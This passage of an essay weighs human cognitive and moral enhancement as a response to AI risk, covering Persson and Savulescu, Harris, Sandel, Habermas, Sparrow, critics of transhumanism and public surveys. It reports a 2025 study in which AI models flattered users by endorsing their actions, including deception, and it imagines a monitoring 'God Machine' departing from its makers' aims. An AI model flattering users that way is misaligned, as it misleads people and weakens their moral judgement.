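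A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and pointed out that almost none of them work on the risk from AI. The commenter later lowered the estimate, but even a tenth of it would be a large group. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with knowing which problems matter. Benson-Tilsen tentatively answers that strategic judgement needs both intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. A higher IQ would help someone with those traits achieve much more, but it is a poor substitute for them.

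If he is right, raising intelligence alone would mostly produce more people like those who already ignore the problem. He gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. A reader of his later post *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) feared "unaligned" enhanced humans and suggested that a charity could offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also agreed to moral enhancement.

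### The mismatch argument

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had reached a similar worry by another route, in "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" (2008) and the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The 2008 argument has five steps:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
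3. In a huge population, a few people are bound to want to do so unless moral enhancement is very widespread.
4. Nobody can yet provide moral enhancement on that scale.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the harm until effective moral enhancement arrives.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend the first step with the example of a driver, who could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd but may never have the chance to save as many. Killing is easier than saving because a life depends on many conditions, and removing one can end it, while preserving it requires keeping nearly all of them in place.

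The third step can be put in numbers. If each of *n* people has the means to destroy the world, and each independently has a probability *p* of using them, the chance that at least one does so is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose that *p* is one in ten million. With a thousand people, the chance of disaster is about 0.01%. With a million it is 9.5%, and with a hundred million it is above 99.99%. Halving *p* for the hundred million would still leave a chance of over 99%, and bringing the chance of disaster down to 10% would require cutting *p* about a hundredfold for everyone. A drug that made people somewhat kinder would therefore do little good once such weapons were common, but would help much more while only a few people had them.

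The later book adds a different kind of threat. Persson and Savulescu (2017), summarising it in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, argue that human morality evolved in small groups whose tools affected only their surroundings and the near future. People still feel strong sympathy for one sufferer in front of them but hardly more for a hundred, and they feel little responsibility for damage they cause jointly with millions of others. Both weaknesses contribute to climate change, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

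Persson and Savulescu's main examples were weapons and climate change, though in 2011 they also named AI among the technologies that might let people destroy life on Earth. AI combines the two threats. Like weapons, it could let a few malicious people do enormous harm, for example by designing a virus. But well-meaning people could also fail to align it. As with carbon emissions, the rewards arrive this year while the danger seems distant, and a company's staff may believe that a rival will go ahead anyway. For now, only a few companies and governments can build the most powerful systems, so the characters of a fairly small number of people matter most.

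Moral enhancement would change the builders' motives but not the AI's goals. Even a perfectly moral builder who didn't know how to align a superhuman AI would fail, unless they refused to build it. Kinder and more far-sighted leaders might be more willing to agree to a halt, and cleverer researchers might then use the pause to work on alignment. On that view, moral enhancement has to come before cognitive enhancement.

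Benson-Tilsen and Persson and Savulescu agree that causing harm is easier than doing good. Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra intelligence will therefore mostly help people do good, while Persson and Savulescu conclude that it will enable more people to cause harm. For AI, much depends on whether anything can restrain those who would misuse the new knowledge or race ahead with it. Benson-Tilsen's conclusion is more plausible during a well-enforced halt to AI development. Without one, the mismatch argument counts heavily against cognitive enhancement on its own, although enhanced people will make less difference to the pace of science as AI takes over more research.

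### Harris and the freedom to fall

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole programme of moral enhancement. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he denies that harming people is easier than helping them, citing the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009. Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues are rare because they require a threat that somebody happens to be able to stop.

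Harris argues more convincingly that a careless or foolish person can cause a catastrophe just as a wicked one can, and that making people kinder would not make them less foolish. This applies well to AI, where an honest mistake may be as dangerous as malice. He also thinks that moral improvement is largely a matter of better reasoning. Racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs, and education and law have done much to reduce it. Delaying cognitive enhancement would also lose lives that faster science might have saved.

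Persson and Savulescu answer that they never wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold, since science may need it to discover moral enhancers. But they deny that reasoning is enough, because people often know what is right and fail to do it, and reasoning does not give psychopaths concern for others. For example, an engineer might be convinced that a project is reckless but stay for the salary. A stronger concern for other people might lead that engineer to quit when better arguments would not.

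Persson and Savulescu have no treatment to offer, however. They discuss oxytocin, a hormone that can increase trust and generosity, but in experiments people who received it were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own to save a group. Such a drug could make AI developers more loyal to their own company or country, which would be the wrong effect. Persson and Savulescu admit that the science is at an early stage and may take too long, so moral enhancement has the same timing problem as cognitive enhancement, and fewer results so far.

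Harris also objects that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's God, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as a good person does now, and nobody thinks good people are unfree because they can't bring themselves to commit murder. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, Thomas Douglas adds that some interventions might only weaken the temptation to act against one's own sincere judgement, and it is hard to see what valuable freedom the patient would lose.

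Persson and Savulescu (2016) test the objection with a thought experiment called the God Machine, which they describe and defend in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. A computer monitors everyone's mental states. When someone is about to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind without their noticing. It allows lesser wrongs such as tax evasion. A person who never considers murder lives exactly as before and deserves the same credit for behaving well. The machine takes away the ability to commit terrible crimes, but Persson and Savulescu think sparing the victims matters far more than this loss. They don't count the machine as moral enhancement, because it leaves people's motives as they were, and they don't expect anyone to build it.

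Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that people can lose a freedom they never try to use. A traveller whose passport the authorities have secretly cancelled has lost something even if he stays at home. That seems correct, but it leaves open how much the loss matters. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that Harris's side still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than people behaving well, a view few victims of serious crimes would share.

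Harris's other objection is more damaging where AI is concerned. A machine able to judge everyone's intentions would have to think for itself, so it might not keep to its makers' programme. It might decide, for instance, that beauty leads people into temptation and arrange for all future children to be born blind. People would have to solve this problem, known as the alignment problem, before they could safely switch on a God Machine, so the machine could not protect them while they worked on it.

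### Advice from a machine

Some philosophers give AI a more modest role in moral enhancement, as an adviser. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose a system that would be impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but would start from the user's own principles. For example, someone who cared about animals and had little money could ask which groceries best fitted both concerns. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* raises the difficulty that people's values change and that they often can't say what those values are.

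In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?* (2021), Francisco Lara objects that earlier proposals, whether based on drugs or AI, did not take the user's autonomy seriously enough. He prefers an assistant that teaches. The version he developed with Jan Deckers, described in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, has no ethical theory of its own. It asks questions, supplies facts and points out flaws in the user's arguments, but leaves the conclusion to the user.

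An example in Nyholm's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* (2023) helps distinguish the two proposals. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, a DeepMind employee placed the stones where the program told him to. He acted like the world's strongest Go player without becoming one. A person who simply follows a moral adviser is in the same position. Lara's assistant, by contrast, is meant to improve its users' own moral reasoning, so that they would still reason well without it.

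The head of an AI company who always took wise advice would do no more damage than one who was wise, so following advice may seem an adequate substitute for enhancement if the aim is only to prevent disasters. But someone has to judge whether the advice is wise, and when the question is whether to trust a powerful AI, asking another AI raises the same question again. Advice also doesn't change the motives of the engineer with the large salary. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that a machine would have to inspire people to act well, because telling them what to do doesn't improve their motives.

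In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) criticise the idea of AI as an oracle. They argue that the only known way people improve morally is by discussing moral questions with each other, which technology can support but should not replace. In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) worries that chatbots carry ethical assumptions that neither developers nor users can see, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the habit of thinking critically. He also fears that chatbots may flatter users by telling them they are right, when good friends and teachers would sometimes disagree.

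An experiment from 2025 supports that last fear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those whose AI flattered them became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those whose AI did not.

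The experiments measured what people said soon afterwards, so they don't show a lasting change of character. They do show that the design of an AI adviser can alter moral judgement in either direction, which is mildly encouraging for Lara. But participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again, so a company selling a Socratic assistant would have to persuade customers to buy an AI that contradicts them.

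## Would it be wrong to change people so that they can match machines?

Even an enhancement that worked in time and made the world safer could be wrong, or could require more sacrifice than anyone may ask of people. The best-known objections of this kind date from the early 2000s, when most people who wanted enhancement wanted better lives for themselves or their children. The philosophers who raised these objections weren't thinking about superhuman AI, so using the objections against enhancement as a response to AI goes beyond what those philosophers said. Some objections become stronger when extended to AI, and others lose nearly all their force.

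### Fitting people to the world

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), the political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the "drive to mastery" behind enhancement, even if enhancement is safe and available to everyone. He argues that people are humbler about their talents when they remember that those talents are not wholly their own doing. Parents learn this humility best because they can't choose what their children will be like, and they lose it if they design a child, even if the child is not harmed. Sandel does not object to curing disease, and he thinks pushy parents who hire a team of tutors already have the same fault as parents who would edit genes.

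Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, replies that trying to bring about something good is not wilfulness. Parents who select for a child's welfare serve a standard they did not invent. If they only wanted to assert their will, they might as well choose traits at random, as nature does. *Against Public‐Facing Religious Bio‐Restrictionism* (2025) adds that a gift needs a giver. If the giver were one's parents or society, they could give enhancements too, so only a divine giver would rule enhancement out. Pope Leo XIV can accept that consequence. His May 2026 encyclical on AI criticises transhumanism for treating progress as the overcoming of human limits, according to the Vatican's Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life.

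The objection about mastery seems weak when an adult wants to enhance himself to help prevent a catastrophe. In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Thomas Douglas considers a man who enhances himself out of concern for the public good. The man is unwilling to accept what nature gave him, but it isn't clear that this gives him any reason to stop. The same reasoning could apply to a researcher who takes a drug to get better at AI alignment.

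Sandel's 2007 book of the same title makes another objection that bears much more directly on AI. He writes that changing human nature to fit the world, rather than the other way round, is "the deepest form of disempowerment", because it distracts people from criticising and improving the world. In a 2007 exchange with the physician and friar Daniel Sulmasy, a colleague likened this to the social model of disability, which holds that society should build ramps rather than treat the wheelchair user as the problem.

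Sandel's objection to changing people to fit the world works well against enhancement for the sake of keeping pace with machines, though he was not writing about AI. Vaccines also change people to fit the world, but we can't stop a virus by negotiating. Superhuman AI would exist only because particular companies had built it and governments had let them. Asking everyone else to have brain surgery so that those companies can carry on puts the burden on the wrong people.

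If the alternative to enhancement is catastrophe, whether the objection still holds depends on what else could prevent the catastrophe. Kahane says that people can use enhancement and political reform together. In principle they can, though a public that expects to be enhanced may press less hard for limits on AI. Vinge and Istvan would say that nobody can stop AI. If they are right, adapting may be humiliating, but it is no more wrong than moving away from a flooding coast. But people partly control whether AI development continues, and the prediction becomes more likely to come true as more people believe it. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan, because the Institute wants governments to change the world first, by halting AI development.

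Sandel also expects an "explosion" of responsibility. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. If people had a duty to keep up with AI, others might blame those who refused an implant and then lost their jobs. Sandel thinks successful people owe something to others largely because talent is a matter of luck, so treating ability as a choice could weaken the case for helping people whom machines had replaced.

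Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, accepts that new abilities bring new duties. For example, a commuter who has just taken a first-aid course must help someone who collapses on the platform, though the day before he could only have waited for the paramedics. Gordon denies that enhanced people would probably fail in their new duties and be unhappier as a result. She seems right, since their new abilities would also help them meet those duties. But her reply concerns enhanced people, and the blame would fall mainly on people who had not been enhanced.

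### A child made for a purpose

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a different objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He thought people need to see themselves as the sole authors of their lives and as the equals of everyone else. Upbringing shapes children too, but a teenager can argue with her parents and reject what they taught her. She can't argue with a choice they made about her genes before she was born. She may feel that somebody else's intentions are part of her body, and she can never choose her parents' genes in return. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can safely assume the child would agree.

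Sandel dislikes designer children but rejects this argument, because nobody chooses their own genes and, without design, chance determines them. Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* (2019), replies that an embryo is not the future person, so parents can alter an embryo and still treat the child as an equal. *Normal Human Variation* points out that the abilities people need to run their own lives also have a biological basis, and that enhancement might improve them. These are good replies when parents choose something generally useful, since a cleverer child will probably have more ways of life to choose from.

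The replies work less well for a child whom parents select to help save humanity, a case Habermas did not discuss. Savulescu mentions saviour siblings, whom parents select to donate cells to a sick brother or sister, and he is surely right that parents can still treat such a child as an end. But a saviour sibling may only have to provide umbilical cord blood at birth, whereas a child selected to solve alignment would grow up knowing that other people had chosen a career for her. Her parents could tell her that she was free to become a violinist instead, which would answer most of Habermas's objection but make the plan less likely to produce alignment researchers.

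Habermas's argument does not apply to adults who choose their own implants, but a milder version of his worry might. In *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), Boyd describes the writer Meghan O'Rourke, who has a chronic illness and at first found that ChatGPT restored her sense of agency. As she trained it to imitate her style, she began to feel as if a ghost had "colonized my brain". She could close the program, but an implant might be harder to turn off.

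Designing children for a public purpose also brings the argument closer to eugenics. Robert Sparrow argued in 2011 that the views of Savulescu and Harris lead to a world much like the one eugenicists wanted a century ago. If parents ought to have the child with the best prospects, and prospects depend partly on other people's prejudices, parents in a racist society have a reason to choose lighter skin. Savulescu had argued in 2001 that eugenics aims at a better population, whereas procreative beneficence is a private matter between parents and the child they hope to have.

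People who want cleverer children because of AI can't give that reply, since the children's purpose would be to protect everybody. They also can't use the defence that Sandel quotes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who says that "state neutrality" about which children parents have distinguishes the new liberal eugenics, because a state that needed alignment researchers would not be neutral. The closest precedent may be the Repository for Germinal Choice, a sperm bank that the philanthropist Robert Graham opened in 1980 to breed very clever babies from Nobel laureates. Few laureates would donate, so he settled for promising young scientists, and the bank closed in 1999.

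The worst crimes of the old eugenics were forced sterilisation and murder, which a voluntary programme like Graham's would not repeat. Sandel thinks there is something wrong with eugenics even without coercion, but the more practical danger is that coercion would return. A government that believed human survival depended on the next generation's intelligence would have a strong motive to pressure parents.

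### Equal rights and one's own efforts

Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that human rights rest on a shared human nature. He called its essential part "Factor X", a bundle of uniquely human traits that gives people their dignity. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview with Joseph Walker about the book, he said he thought it unlikely that anyone would deliberately breed an underclass, and more likely that elites would gradually separate themselves genetically. Medieval aristocrats were taller than the poor because they ate better, and he thinks this difference made it easier to believe in social ranks.

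*Normal Human Variation* replies that natural genetic differences already cause much inequality, and that enhancing people at the lower end could reduce it. People of very different intelligence already have one vote each. Fukuyama's better point is about what people would come to believe, and this worry applies more to a small group of enhanced researchers than to a programme open to everyone. But if superhuman AI arrives, the people who control it could have far more power over others than a few enhanced researchers would.

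When Walker asked whether biotechnology or AI was more likely to bring about a posthuman future, Fukuyama said it could be both and that he expected a "gradual merger of computers and human brains", but he did not want to speculate. He was more definite in his fear that genetic engineering could one day remove people's willingness to take risks, since all societies want people to follow rules. He did not connect this with AI safety, but it is a good reason to be careful about governments that offer moral enhancement. A treatment that made engineers more cautious might also make them less likely to report their employer.

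President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, which was chaired by the physician Leon Kass and included Sandel and Fukuyama, argued in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) that an achievement is less a person's own when it comes from a drug or device. Someone who practises understands how the effort leads to the improvement, whereas a pill works whether or not the person taking it understands how. This difference matters in sport, where the performance is the point, but much less in preventing a disaster. If the alternative is to leave the work to machines, as in Danaher's hospital, enhanced people at least still do it themselves.

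In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, announced a Council on AI Ethics modelled on Kass's council, though he is not a member. The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers* says that the new council's first publication, written by Boyd, reflects Kass's interest in what it means to stay human. Boyd's document opposes transhumanism, which it sums up as "if you can't beat 'em, join 'em", and gives Altman's merge as its example.

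Boyd contrasts two ideas of what a better mind is for. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "significant cognitive disadvantage" against colleagues and competitors. In 1894 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told the founders of a school for the descendants of slaves that to deny people education was to deny them the means of freedom. Someone who shares Douglass's view could want to be cleverer even if machines were cleverer still, without having to compare themselves with the machines. That is a good reason to doubt that matching machines is a worthwhile aim in itself, but it doesn't rebut the argument that enhancement could keep everyone alive.

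### Yesterday's child

Advocates of genetic enhancement tend to assume that the technology will improve quickly. Sparrow (2019) argues in *Yesterday's Child* that if it does, children conceived in 2035 will have much better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 will have better ones still. Because nobody can edit the embryo they grew from, each group of children would become obsolete, as phones do. Sparrow thinks this would blur the line between people and products that Habermas wanted to protect.

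Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, describes the working life that might result. People now spend perhaps twenty or thirty years at their best compared with others. In what he calls an "enhanced rat race", they would have two or three years in their early twenties before competing with younger people who had better enhancements. Implants might not solve the problem. Deaf children benefit most from cochlear implants fitted early, because the brain has to learn to interpret the signals, and brain implants for healthy people might also need to be fitted early. If so, parents would have to choose the implants, and Habermas's objection would apply to merger as well.

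Sparrow assumed that enhancements would improve about as fast as consumer electronics, and he deliberately left out runaway technological progress. Applied to AI, his argument creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to keep pace. If enhancements improve slowly, people will fall behind machines. If they improve quickly, most people will fall behind both the machines and their younger siblings. A single round of enhancement during a halt would largely avoid this.

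Savulescu answers that people can't become obsolete, even if their genes can, and that they can learn to control envy and regret. He says he would be "furious" if his parents could have doubled his lifespan to 160 years but the law had forbidden it because people born ten years later might live to 320. He is right about lifespan, because eighty extra years are worth having whatever anybody else gets. Extra intelligence would also be worth having for its own sake, but if its purpose is to compete with a machine, it loses most of its value once the machine moves ahead again.

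In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, his reply to Sparrow, Danaher argues that robots and AI are a much more immediate source of obsolescence than gene editing. He also argues that being outperformed lowers a person's worth only if worth depends on output. He would rather people gave up that idea and found value in relationships, personal fulfilment and play. Enhancement could still be useful, for example by making people more playful or more attentive to the present.

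If he is right, nobody owes it to themselves or to society to remain as productive as a computer. People would still need an income, so his solution works only if the machines' owners share what the machines produce. His solution also doesn't address the safety argument, since people who no longer judge themselves by their output could still lose control of AI.

### Who is selling the remedy?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the movement behind the idea. Their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL bundle" takes its name from the initials of seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British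 Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the same ideologies now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They want engineers to build AI systems for well-defined tasks instead, because engineers can test such systems properly.

The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist, replied to earlier versions of this criticism in a 2023 essay with Eli Sennesh. They said that critics who use the label lump together people who disagree with one another, treat their connections rather like a conspiracy, and ignore a long left-wing tradition of hoping for technological progress. Hughes had argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that governments should make enhancement safe and available to everyone.

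An argument with disreputable origins may still be sound, so Huxley's politics don't settle whether cleverer people would make AI safer. Danaher's 2016 version of the argument started from conservative ideas about keeping what one values. But the history is a useful warning, because eugenicists were also confident that they could rank people by intelligence and that the future depended on those at the top. It is a reason to ask who would choose the candidates for enhancement and what would happen to everyone else.

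Torres (2026) asks a similar question about merging with machines and answers that the "tech oligarchs" will never let the masses join them. Torres's evidence is mostly that billionaires live in gated communities and build bunkers, which doesn't prove much, since companies usually want as many customers as they can get. But high prices could exclude people even if no one intends it. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that Orchid Health charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, on top of about $15,000 for a round of IVF, so screening ten embryos would cost about $40,000 in total. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's committees called the technique unproven.

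Some of the people selling the remedy are also helping to create the danger. Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, and D'Agostino notes that he was also an early investor in Genomic Prediction, the first company to sell embryo screening of this kind. Musk has an AI company as well as Neuralink. People should therefore discount what these men say about how inevitable the danger is, though their conflict of interest doesn't show that the implants will fail. Those who are creating the danger should also stop before they tell others to buy protection from it.

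### What Americans think

In a November 2021 survey published in March 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, while 56% thought it would be a bad idea and the rest were unsure. Most (78%) would not want such an implant themselves. About six in ten said the chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off.

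The same survey asked about gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, and 30% called it a good idea and 30% a bad one. But when Pew asked in 2018 about editing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent, 80% said this would take medical technology too far. People seem less opposed to selecting embryos. In a survey that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, about 38% said they would probably screen embryos to improve a child's chances of getting into a top college, if they were already using IVF and the screening were free.

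Pew ran its survey a year before ChatGPT appeared and did not ask whether people should enhance themselves to keep up with AI. Opinions may have shifted in either direction since then. The results still suggest that a government could not count on most adults to volunteer for implants, so a universal programme would probably need compulsion or heavy pressure.

Pressure to enhance can come from businesses as well as governments. In the autumn of 2025, Nucleus Genomics ran advertisements in the New York subway telling parents to "Have a smarter baby". Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that once such services exist, responsible parents face decisions that nobody had to make before. If employers came to expect implants, a worker could sign the consent form despite having little choice, and a survey could then wrongly count her as a willing user.

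Surveys can't show whether people have an obligation to enhance their cognition. Majorities have often been wrong about what they owed other people. Someone may also dislike the thought of brain surgery and still have a duty to undergo it, as a parent might have a duty to give a kidney to a dying child. But the parent knows the transplant will probably work, and we can't be as confident about surgery to enhance cognition.
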